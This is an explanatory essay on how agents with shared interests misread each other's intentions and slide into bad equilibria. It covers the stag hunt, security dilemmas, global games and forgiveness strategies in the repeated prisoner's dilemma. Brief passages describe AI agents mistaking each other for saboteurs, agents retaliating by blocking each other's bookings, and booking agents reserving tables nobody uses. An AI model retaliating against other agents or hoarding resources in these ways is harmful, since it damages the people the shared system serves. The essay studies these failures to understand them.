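# Misread Intentions Between Cooperating Agents: How Small Errors Grow into Bad Joint Outcomes

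## What counts as misreading a partner's intentions?

Agents with largely shared interests can still do badly together when one takes the other's mistake, silence or unfamiliar habit for hostility and responds in kind. Suppose two translators split a long manual and agree to swap halves on Monday to check each other's terminology. On Monday the first translator's network goes down, and his half doesn't arrive. The second decides that he has dropped the job for better-paid work, so she doesn't send hers. When he comes online on Tuesday and finds no file from her, he concludes that she was never serious and starts looking for other clients. Both wanted the manual finished, and before the network failed, both meant to keep the agreement.

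The psychologists Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) give an even smaller example in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*. An e-mail goes unanswered because of a network failure, and the person waiting resolves, "Next time, I will make him wait as well." Game theorists have studied such misunderstandings since the 1980s, largely by computer simulation, and psychologists have since reproduced them in laboratory experiments with people. More recently, AI researchers have taken an interest because AI systems increasingly deal with one another as well as with people.

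### Agents, intentions and two games

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) take an equally broad view in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They argue that cooperation problems among people, machines and organisations have much in common, though they expect machines to succeed and fail at cooperating in some ways that people do not.

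The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. For misunderstandings between partners, it is enough to distinguish the action an agent meant to take from the goal behind it. The first translator meant to send a file, and his goal was a finished manual, but his partner got both wrong. Neither sense requires much mental activity. Van Lange and colleagues allow that an intended outcome may involve no conscious thought at all, so one can speak of a program's intentions without settling whether it thinks.

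An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on how to get learning programs to cooperate, that equilibria are often rather bad for the agents in them. An equilibrium is bad if some other available outcome would be better for every agent.

Two games show how this happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, each either cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives A's payoff first, then B's.

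| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so joint defection is the only equilibrium when they play once. This outcome is bad for both, since each would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

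The stag hunt goes back to a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001).

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here "stag together" and "hare together" are both equilibria, but the second is worse for both agents. A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, hunting stag is worth 2 on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so A hunts hare.

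Baumann separates two reasons for defecting. Greed is what an agent gains by defecting rather than cooperating when its partner cooperates, and fear is what it saves by defecting when its partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so both favor defection. In the stag hunt, fear is 3 but greed is minus 1, so a hunter who abandons a willing partner for a hare ends up worse off. Provided both hunters know the payoffs, a hunter who goes after the hare does so because they doubt the other, and a partner who attributes the choice to selfishness has misread the motive.

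A false belief about a partner can do damage in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in a single round, where the trouble lies in the payoffs. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one, and lets the agents choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. That choice has the structure of a stag hunt, in which joint cooperation is an equilibrium but an agent has reason to cooperate only if it trusts its partner to do the same.

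### Four sources of misreading

A misreading is a false belief about another agent's intention, whatever caused it. The belief can also be too favorable. Van Lange and colleagues imagine Peter, who goes to a café after work to drink with his friends, finds none of them there, and goes home. His wife is grateful that he is early, though he hadn't meant to be. Misreadings like this rarely start conflicts. The psychologists argue that people look harder for a motive when an outcome has hurt them, so accidents that harm a partner change that partner's opinion more than lucky ones do.

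An execution error occurs when an agent does something other than what it meant to do. The translator's undelivered file is one example. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people responsible for them, describes a more current one, in which an operator sets up a program to monitor prices, configures it badly, and swamps another company's service with requests. The company sees the traffic but can't link it to the account behind it. The operator wanted a list of prices, but the company could reasonably guess from its evidence that this was an attack.

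If the translator sends his file on time but his partner's spam filter catches it, this is a perception error, because he did exactly what he meant to do and she saw something else. She can't tell this from a network failure, since either way she has no file on Monday. After a network failure he knows he owes her an explanation, but here he doesn't know that anything needs explaining, so her coldness on Tuesday will seem unprovoked to him.

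Execution and perception errors together make up noise. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the small probability of such an accident the "noise level". Experimenters do not always separate the two kinds of error. Van Lange and colleagues deliberately merge them, defining noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner does not. This definition covers the network failure but not the spam filter, at least until someone mentions the missing file.

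An agent can also see an action correctly but infer the wrong motive. Dafoe and colleagues mention a self-driving car that idles in a narrow car park while waiting for a vehicle ahead to pull out. The driver behind can see that the car is not moving but not why, and may blame a malfunction or bad manners. Psychologists have long found that people tend to attribute behaviour to character and intent even when the situation caused it. Software agents that communicate in words also have to infer each other's motives. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tests this ability in language models by asking them whether a set of statements supports a given conclusion about someone's hidden intention.

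Finally, an action may follow a convention that the observer does not know. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting emergency vehicles through, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems, but two drivers with opposite habits would block the road even if they were more capable.

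Hammond and colleagues counted blocked roads and did not measure beliefs, so strictly speaking their experiment does not show a misreading. A misreading would occur if a driver who had pulled over in the way he thought was right saw the other car cross the ambulance's path and concluded that its driver was inconsiderate. Baumann describes the same danger for learning programs. An agent that does not understand how its partner models the situation can mistake cooperation for defection, or the reverse.

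Better equipment would remove much of the noise, but it wouldn't help with the idling car or the ambulance, where the observer receives every signal intact and still draws the wrong conclusion. Results about noise therefore don't automatically apply to every kind of misunderstanding.

### Conflicts of interest and shared mistakes

Many partnerships fail without any misreading, because two agents can understand each other very well and still want incompatible things. The test for misreading is whether the trouble would go away if each agent knew for certain what the other intends and why. In the stag hunt, the trouble would go away, because A does best by joining B once A knows that B is going for the stag. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would be just as tempted to defect, since defecting would earn A 5 instead of 3.

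Most real cases involve some misunderstanding and some conflict of interest. Dafoe and colleagues place interactions on a scale from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They note that two agents with two options each can play 144 different games, counting only differences in how each agent ranks the four outcomes, and that in the overwhelming majority the agents have at least some interest in common. So a quarrel doesn't prove that the agents' interests are entirely opposed or that they only misunderstood each other.

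Hammond and colleagues draw the line elsewhere in their well-known classification of multi-agent failures. They use "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The terms are still in use. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of rule enforcement in a simulated society of AI agents, counts crime in that society as conflict in this sense. The classification is based on what the agents want and leaves open why they failed. The translators' quarrel would therefore count as conflict, since each also cares about their own fee, even though a broken network was its only cause. "Conflict of interest" is more useful in a narrower sense, for the part of the trouble that would remain if the agents fully knew each other's intentions.

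Agents can have a real conflict and also misread each other's intentions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, coding agents with incompatible instructions mistook one another for deliberate saboteurs.

Partners can also fail because they share a factual mistake, which can look like a misreading. Suppose the translators swap their halves on time and trust each other completely, but both have worked from a glossary that the client withdrew last year. The manual comes out wrong, but neither translator has a false belief about the other, so understanding each other's intentions better would not have prevented the error. AI agents may be especially prone to this, because many of them can run on the same model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that when one such agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make the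 same one.

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. A misreading may need only an explanation, or a little patience while the facts come out. Van Lange and colleagues expect generosity to work well when mutual retaliation began with an accident, but to do little when the partner is competitive and meant the harm, since a generous agent may then invite exploitation. A conflict of interest calls for changing what the agents stand to gain or what they can commit to do. Dafoe and colleagues observe that even the prisoner's dilemma leads to cooperation if one agent can credibly commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. The translators with the old glossary need information from outside, because talking to each other may only make them more confident in their terms.

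The payoffs give some idea of how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Suppose a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has just defected. If the partner means to defect for good, an agent that treats this as an accident and keeps cooperating earns 0 a round instead of 1. If the defection was an accident, and punishment drives both agents into steady defection, each earns 1 a round instead of 3. With these payoffs, the second error does more harm, and it harms both agents. That is some reason to give a partner the benefit of the doubt, but hardly a reason to do so every time, because a partner that can count on forgiveness can defect whenever it likes, earn 5, and claim that a network error was responsible.

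### How one error becomes many

A misreading on its own may cause only one late file or one lost round. The larger losses come from cascades, in which each response to an error causes further harmful responses. A cascade can spread in three ways.

An error can keep affecting two agents as each responds to the other's last move. Van Lange and colleagues call this the echo effect, Robert Axelrod's term, and note that a single accident can start it between two agents that both play tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

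A misreading can spread through a group. The second translator tells the agency that her partner is unreliable, and editors who have never worked with him stop offering him jobs. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors that would be tolerable in isolation may compound in networks of AI agents.

A misreading can also affect learning, when an agent changes its habits to fit what it believes has happened. The second translator decides never to swap drafts with anyone again, so never finds out that most people send the file. Baumann sees a related weakness in learning programs, which pick up the immediate gain from defecting far more easily than the slow damage it does to later cooperation.

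## Why can agents that want nearly the same thing end up with an outcome bad for all?

Two agents can reach a bad equilibrium even if neither makes a mistake. In the stag hunt, a lack of trust is enough. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, while hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does. A hunter who thinks the partner is less than 75% likely to hunt stag will therefore choose hare.

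This threshold depends on how much a hunter loses by hunting stag alone. If a lone stag hunter got 2 instead of 0, hunting stag would yield an average of 4p + 2(1 − p), and a 50% chance of company would be enough. In terms of greed and fear, the threshold in a stag hunt is fear / (fear − greed), which is 3 / (3 + 1) with the original payoffs.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) applies the stag hunt to relations between states. He argues that a hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond once an aggressor had shown its aims. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and no such time, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.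 On this account, Austria acted more aggressively because it was more exposed, but a neighbor could easily have mistaken this for a greater desire for power.

### How a small doubt spreads

A doubt much smaller than a quarter can do the same damage if each agent also has to allow for the other's doubts.

Suppose that hares are worth more to some agents than to others. Each agent's value for a hare lies between 3.00 and 4.02, with every value in that range equally likely. Both agents know the range, but each knows only its own value. A shared stag is still worth 4. About 2% of agents value a hare above 4.00 and so prefer it to a shared stag. In about 96% of pairs, both agents would rather hunt the stag together.

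The 2% hunt hare regardless of what they expect their partners to do. Everyone else therefore faces at least a 2% chance of hunting alone, which lowers the value of hunting stag from 4 to about 3.92. An agent that values a hare at 3.95 would have hunted stag with a partner it was sure of, but now it hunts hare. Its partner can work this out and becomes even less sure that the agent will hunt stag.

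| Step | Agents that hunt hare | Share of all agents | Most that stag is worth to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with a value above 4.00 | 2% | 3.92 |
| 2 | Those above about 3.92 | 10% | 3.61 |
| 3 | Those above about 3.61 | 40% | 2.41 |
| 4 | Everyone | 100% | – |

After the third step, hunting stag is worth less than the lowest value any agent puts on a hare. The agents reason through all these steps before any of them chooses, so there is no first defection to forgive.

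Making the committed hare hunters rarer only delays the collapse. If they made up 0.1% of agents instead of 2%, with the other values still spread evenly from 3.00 upward, the argument would need two more steps. The argument keeps going because at every step some agents are close to indifferent. If 98% of agents valued a hare at exactly 3 and the rest at 4.02, hunting stag would be worth 3.92 to the majority, so they could safely hunt it.

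In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model an arms race based on this mechanism. Two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. If only one builds, it gains a small amount μ and the other loses d, which is larger than any possible c. Governments with a cost below μ build regardless of what the other does. All others would prefer that neither built.

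Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both governments will certainly build if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost. F(c) × d is the loss a government with cost c expects from staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost builds. If that loss is at least c, the government builds too, which alarms governments with slightly higher costs. An even spread of costs always meets the condition, and the hare example has the same structure. The condition fails if low-cost governments are rare enough, because a government that finds weapons expensive then has little reason to expect an armed opponent.

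In this equilibrium, each agent correctly expects the other to arm, or to hunt hare. An agent can still misread its partner's intentions afterwards, when it looks back at the partner's choice. Every kind of agent hunts hare, so the choice carries no information about what the partner wanted, and an agent that concludes "my partner never wanted the stag" is wrong about 98 times in 100. Baliga and Sjöström show that the contagion cannot occur if both sides know even one government's preferences for certain, so the bad outcome comes from missing information and not from the payoffs themselves.

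The best-known version of this problem is the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered three cases, in which Britain built a line, Russia built one, or both did, and it concluded in favor of building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

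Jervis thinks such spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström disagree, since the governments in their model understand the situation perfectly and arm anyway. If Jervis is right, explaining the dilemma to leaders should help, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model an explanation changes nothing unless it also gives each side information about the other.

We can't tell from the historical evidence how often distrust is the real cause. Baliga and Sjöström cite historians who blame the naval race before the First World War on mutual distrust between Britain and Germany. But they assume in their model that most governments want peace, so the model isn't evidence that these two did. They also describe a case in which more suspicion would have served Britain better. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention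 of keeping the agreement.

### Uncertain payoffs and lost messages

In the arms-race model, a government can't infer the other's cost from its own. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) reaches a similar result from nearly the opposite assumption. In a global game, chance determines both players' payoffs, and each player observes them with a small error. This error concerns what the outcomes are worth, unlike the noise that distorts moves.

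Suppose a hare is worth the same to both hunters, anywhere from below 0 to above 4, and each hunter estimates that value with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is clearly above 4 takes the hare. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 4, the partner's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least an even chance that the partner takes the hare. Hunting stag is then worth at most 2, so this hunter takes the hare too. The same argument then applies to slightly lower estimates, and it continues downward in steps about the size of the error.

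A matching argument starts from low estimates. A hunter who thinks that a hare is worth less than nothing always hunts stag, which makes stag safer for a hunter with a slightly higher estimate. The two arguments meet at 2, so a hunter chooses hare whenever their estimate is above 2. If a hare is worth 3, both hunters therefore choose hare, however small the error in their estimates, as long as it is not zero.

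Van Damme and Carlsson prove this for two-player games with two actions each. As the error shrinks toward zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant action, which in a symmetric game is the best choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to take either action. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the result to many players and actions in *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*. There is still only one outcome in the limit, but it may depend on the details of the error, so the theory is less useful for predicting what a large group will do.

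In the arms-race model, two governments both arm because neither knows how expensive the other finds weapons. This happens even when both find weapons so expensive that each would choose restraint if it thought the other had a 50% chance of arming.

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that two rational players can fail to coordinate even after a long exchange of confirmations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* explains the argument with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. There is a 51% chance that A is the right choice for both. Otherwise both would do best by choosing B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than a joint B would have earned her. Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. If it calls for B, her computer sends Joanna an e-mail, Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation,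 and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

If Joanna receives nothing, she can be about 99% sure that the situation calls for A, so she chooses A. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. Joanna is therefore slightly more likely than not to have received nothing and to choose A, so B is too risky for Lizzi. Joanna faces the same problem if she has received one message but heard nothing after her computer confirmed it, because the confirmation may not have reached Lizzi. The same reasoning applies at every later stage. After a hundred confirmations, both know that B would be better, and each knows that the other knows, but both still choose A.

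The agents lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. After any finite number of confirmations, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

### How far do people reason?

One objection is that people don't reason this way. Alaoui and Penta note that in many experiments people take only a few steps of the "she thinks that I think" kind, though they may take more when the stakes are higher. Strzalecki proves in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* that if players reason only to a limited depth, predictions about them no longer depend on the remotest layers of belief. Two such players can choose B once they have exchanged enough confirmations.

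The objection is stronger against the e-mail game than against the hare example, which needs only four steps. If all agents stopped after the second step, about 10% would hunt hare, and if they stopped after the third, about 40% would.

People don't stop reasoning about each other only because they can't go further. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, found that limited reasoning ability did not explain why at least 60% of their subjects departed from the standard assumption that players are rational and expect rationality of one another. One natural explanation is that these subjects doubted the other person's reasoning. If so, someone might think further ahead when their partner has a reputation for cleverness.

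Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, argue that when people can't establish common knowledge, they guess what others know and intend. Because these guesses go only a few layers deep, people are prone to coordination failures.

Experiments with global games suggest that people often reach the predicted choice through simpler reasoning than the theory assumes. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups whose members all saw the same information about payoffs with groups whose members each received a private signal. Behavior differed only slightly between the two, although in theory the difference in information should matter a great deal. People with common information leaned toward the equilibrium with the better payoff, while people with private signals stayed closer to the theory's prediction.

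Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, then tested games in which the players' payoffs differed. In these games, the full global-game theory and a cruder rule make different predictions. Under the cruder rule, a player assumes that every possible share of the others choosing an action is equally likely, and picks the best response. This rule predicted individual choices better. That is not reassuring for the original stag hunt, because with only one partner the rule amounts to assuming a fifty-fifty chance that the partner hunts the stag. A hunter who assumes this takes the hare without any chain of reasoning.

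### When understanding each other does not help

In the stag hunt, the problem disappears once each hunter is sure the other will hunt stag. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which such assurance doesn't solve the problem, even though the agents want almost the same thing.

Two AI agents each provide one part of a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and its users care only about its overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if that agent chose the lower level, or 2 if both chose the same level.

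When both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 gives up one point of quality but collects the whole bonus instead of half, so it earns 10. Its partner's payoff falls to 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, and the same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up there if they pursued only their own agent's payoff.

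A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but the result is the same on a longer scale. With quality levels from 0 to 1,000, the same bonus would be only 0.4% of the scale, and the only equilibrium would still be at 0. Adding levels can therefore bring the alignment between the agents and the people they serve as close to perfect as one likes without changing the equilibrium.

The agents can reach this outcome without misreading each other. If one agent were certain that the other would choose 7, and knew exactly why, it would still choose 6. Better mutual understanding would not fix the problem, and ignorance can even help. An agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and treats all eight levels as equally likely, does best by choosing 3 or 4. Two such agents would provide a mediocre service, but a better one than two agents that predict each other perfectly would.

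Conitzer and Oesterheld consider remedies that change the game. The agents could play repeatedly, give up options in small steps that the other can verify, or read each other's source code before choosing. However, Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that a repeated game can have a vast number of equilibria, and the agents still have to settle on one.

### Agents built by different developers

Settling on one equilibrium is especially hard if separate developers build the agents. Suppose two companies share a machine that only one can use each night, and each has an agent that books it. The first company's agent learned to take alternate nights through self-play, or training against copies of itself. The second company's agent learned to divide nights by workload, which gives the first company one night in three and the second company two. Either rule works if both agents follow it and respond to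 violations by blocking bookings.

When the two agents meet, their rules agree on only half the nights. If the first company gets the first night under both rules, over six nights both agents claim the machine on two nights and neither claims it on one. Each agent registers a violation and starts blocking the other's bookings. This time the agents do misread each other, because each treats as cheating what the other's developer considers a fair rule. Cars with different traffic habits have similar trouble, but these agents also punish each other. Neither developer would have found the fault by testing its own agent against copies of itself, since both agents passed that test.

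*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which a society steers toward good equilibria and away from harmful ones. It argues that AI systems can each meet their own specification perfectly and still tip a shared system into a bad equilibrium. In its imaginary opening scenario, competing booking agents reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty. The paper, which is an argument rather than an experiment, also suggests that the timing and scale of a system's release may help determine which equilibrium follows.

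Separately built agents may also start with different prior beliefs, which are their assumptions about a partner before they have any evidence about it. Suppose two agents face the original stag hunt, and both reason correctly but have no evidence about each other. One developer trained its agent on records of reliable partners, so it gives a new partner a 90% chance of hunting stag. The other agent learned from records of less reliable partners and puts the chance at 60%. The threshold for hunting stag is 75%, so the first agent hunts stag and gets nothing, while the second takes the hare. If both had started at 60%, each would at least have had a hare.

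Game theory models often leave this problem out by giving all players the same prior beliefs. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, for example, the two governments know the same distribution of costs. Developers who want their agents to start with the same beliefs have to arrange it, perhaps by agreeing in advance on how to turn a shared record into a first estimate.

The stakes are higher when one agent makes a threat. Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if punished, so it should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be real. The threatening agent assumes the target puts the chance at 50%, and irrevocably commits to punishing a refusal. In fact the target puts the chance at 20% and refuses, so the threatening agent carries out a punishment that it too would have preferred to avoid. The agents' interests do conflict, but the punishment happens only because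 the threatening agent is wrong about what the target believes. Asking the target may not help, since it has a reason to say it doubts the threat whether or not it does.

### Guessing at an action one cannot see

These problems may remain even when agents have exactly the same goal and know it. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies games in which every agent receives the same payoff, but one agent can't see what another is doing. That agent has to rate its own options by assuming, for example, the best case, the worst case or the average.

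One advantage of optimism is that if the agent assumes its unseen partner is doing whatever is best for both, the best joint outcome remains an equilibrium and the guessing creates no new equilibria. The assumption tends to be self-fulfilling because the partner has the same payoff and wants to choose the best response.

That protection can fail if two agents can't see each other. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If each assumes the other will make the matching choice, left and right look equally good to both, and they can still crash.

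Learning can lead agents away from the best outcome even when only one action is hidden. Brown and colleagues consider agents that take turns revising their choices, usually picking the best response but occasionally trying something worse. When every agent can see every action, this process favors the best joint outcome in the long run. But they construct a three-agent game in which hiding one action from one agent makes the process end up near the worst outcome, however that agent fills the gap. The agent can't tell a good option from a slightly worse one and sometimes picks the worse one. A third agent, which sees everything, adapts to that choice, and its response leads the first agent to move again. Each round of adjustment slightly lowers the common payoff. In one version, the hidden action can never change that payoff by more than 2% of its maximum, but after nearly a hundred such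 rounds the agents are left with at most 2% of the maximum.

Hiding the action from more agents can improve the outcome. Brown and colleagues prove that if nobody else can see the action and everyone is optimistic about it, the same learning process leads to outcomes that fall short of the best possible by at most the amount the hidden action can change them. In the example, the outcome is at least 98% of the maximum. The other agents all lack the same information, so none of them adapts to a mistake that another can't recognize. Brown and colleagues do not recommend that designers cut communication links on this basis.

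These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how often real systems fail this way. The long decline can happen only in games with many possible combinations of actions. For three agents with two options each, and a hidden action that changes the payoff by at most 0.1% of the maximum, another result in the paper guarantees at least 93% of the best payoff if the agent's guess stays within the range of possible payoffs. The agents in the model also have no memory, and Brown and colleagues think agents that can learn from past payoffs might do better.

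## How does one mistaken move become lasting retaliation, and how much forgiveness stops it?

Agents that have settled into cooperation can still lose it by accident. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and both use tit-for-tat. As long as neither errs, they cooperate and each earn 3 per round. In round 10, A means to cooperate but defects by mistake.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
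|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 10 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 11 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 12 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 13 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 11, B copies A's defection, while A cooperates because B cooperated in round 10. They swap roles in round 12 and every round after, so each now averages 2.5 a round. A player using tit-for-tat needs no beliefs about anyone's intentions, but it responds to every defection as if it were deliberate. A even retaliates when B's defection was only a response to A's own mistake.

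The feud continues until someone errs again. Suppose A is about to cooperate and B is about to defect. If B cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated, and they return to steady cooperation. If A defects by mistake, both have defected, and each keeps copying the other's defection and earns 1 a round. The two errors are equally likely, so about half of all feuds end in cooperation and half in mutual defection. Once both are defecting, a single further error does not restore cooperation, because it only starts another alternating feud.

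With a noise level of 1%, the chance that exactly one of the two players errs in any round is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 2%, so an alternating feud lasts about 50 rounds on average. A spell of mutual defection lasts about as long. Since some feuds turn into mutual defection and then start again, the players take about 150 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. By then, A's slip has lowered each player's score by about 150 points.

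### Why less noise is not enough

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even a tiny amount of noise ruins tit-for-tat in the long run. In the proof, players A and B both use tit-for-tat, so A's move in round 1 sets B's move in round 2, which sets A's move in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts a second, independent chain, and every round contains one move from each chain. Both chains start with cooperation, and each error flips all later moves in its chain, from cooperation to defection or back. A chain's current move is therefore a defection whenever the chain has had an odd number of errors.

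If ε is the noise level, the probability of an odd number of errors after n moves is (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ) / 2. For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, (1 − 2ε)ⁿ approaches 0 as n grows, so this probability approaches one half. If two independent chains each carry a defection half the time, all four outcomes occur equally often. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose each move by tossing a coin.

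A lower noise level makes feuds rarer but longer. At 0.1% noise, A and B slip a tenth as often as at 1%, but each feud lasts ten times as long. The lower level helps if the game ends early. After 100 moves, the probability that a chain carries a defection is 43% at 1% noise, but only 9% at 0.1%.

Few real agents copy each other this mechanically. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mention the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union in September 1983. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The two superpowers responded angrily to each other, but the escalation was short.

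Grim trigger is far less forgiving than tit-for-tat: a player using it cooperates until its partner defects once, and then defects forever. If A defects by mistake in round 10, B defects from round 11 onward, and A responds by defecting from round 12 onward. At 1% noise, two such players can expect their first error after about 50 rounds, and from then on each earns about 1 a round. Tit-for-tat players average more than twice that, even though they do no better than if they chose their moves by tossing a coin.

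Grim trigger appeals to theorists because no punishment is harsher, so it can sustain cooperation where milder threats would fail. Axelrod (2000) points out in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that this works only if the partner knows about the threat in advance. Axelrod had held two tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and tit-for-tat won both. In the second, grim trigger came 52nd out of 62 entries, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Other programs occasionally defected to test the response, and grim trigger then defected against them for the rest of the game. That tournament had no noise. With noise, a partner can set off the same punishment without meaning to defect.

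### How much can a player safely forgive?

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections. A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but also cooperates after some defections, say one in three, chosen at random. After A's slip, B retaliates with probability 2/3. If B does, A retaliates with probability 2/3, and so on. On average, a slip leads to two retaliations before someone forgives, and each player loses about 1.5 points instead of 150.

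The two chains of moves also give the long-run rate of cooperation. At 1% noise, a cooperative move leads to a defection 1% of the time. A defection leads to cooperation if the next player forgives it and makes no error, or means to retaliate and errs. The probability of this is 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.337. If x is the share of cooperative moves, then in the long run changes in the two directions must balance:

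0.01x = 0.337(1 − x)

This gives x ≈ 0.97. Two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time and earn about 2.97 a round.

An obvious objection is that a partner will take advantage. Molander's answer is that a player can add some generosity without exposing itself to exploitation. Theorists write T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5 here), R for the reward for joint cooperation (3), P for the punishment of joint defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). The highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is

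min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term covers a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The partner gains T − R = 2 when it defects. If g is the probability of forgiveness, the partner faces retaliation in the next round with probability 1 − g. Retaliation reduces its payoff by R − S = 3, so its expected loss is 3(1 − g). Defecting brings no net gain if this loss is at least 2, so g must be no more than 1/3.

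The second term covers a partner that always defects, which earns T whenever the generous player forgives and P the rest of the time, for an average of 5g + (1 − g). This is no better than 3 if g is at most 1/2. The smaller of the two limits applies, so g can be at most one third here. A more complicated pattern of cheating would not help the partner, because the generous player responds only to the partner's last move. Over a long game, every other pattern is therefore a mixture of these two and constant cooperation.

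The table below compares different amounts of forgiveness. The second and third columns assume 1% noise, while the last two leave noise out.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Payoff to a partner that defects every second round | Payoff to a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
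| 10% | 92% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 33% | 97% | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 98% | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first 10%. Raising the rate from 10% to one third adds only 0.06 points a round and removes the entire safety margin, so an agent that is unsure of its partner has good reason to stay well below one third.

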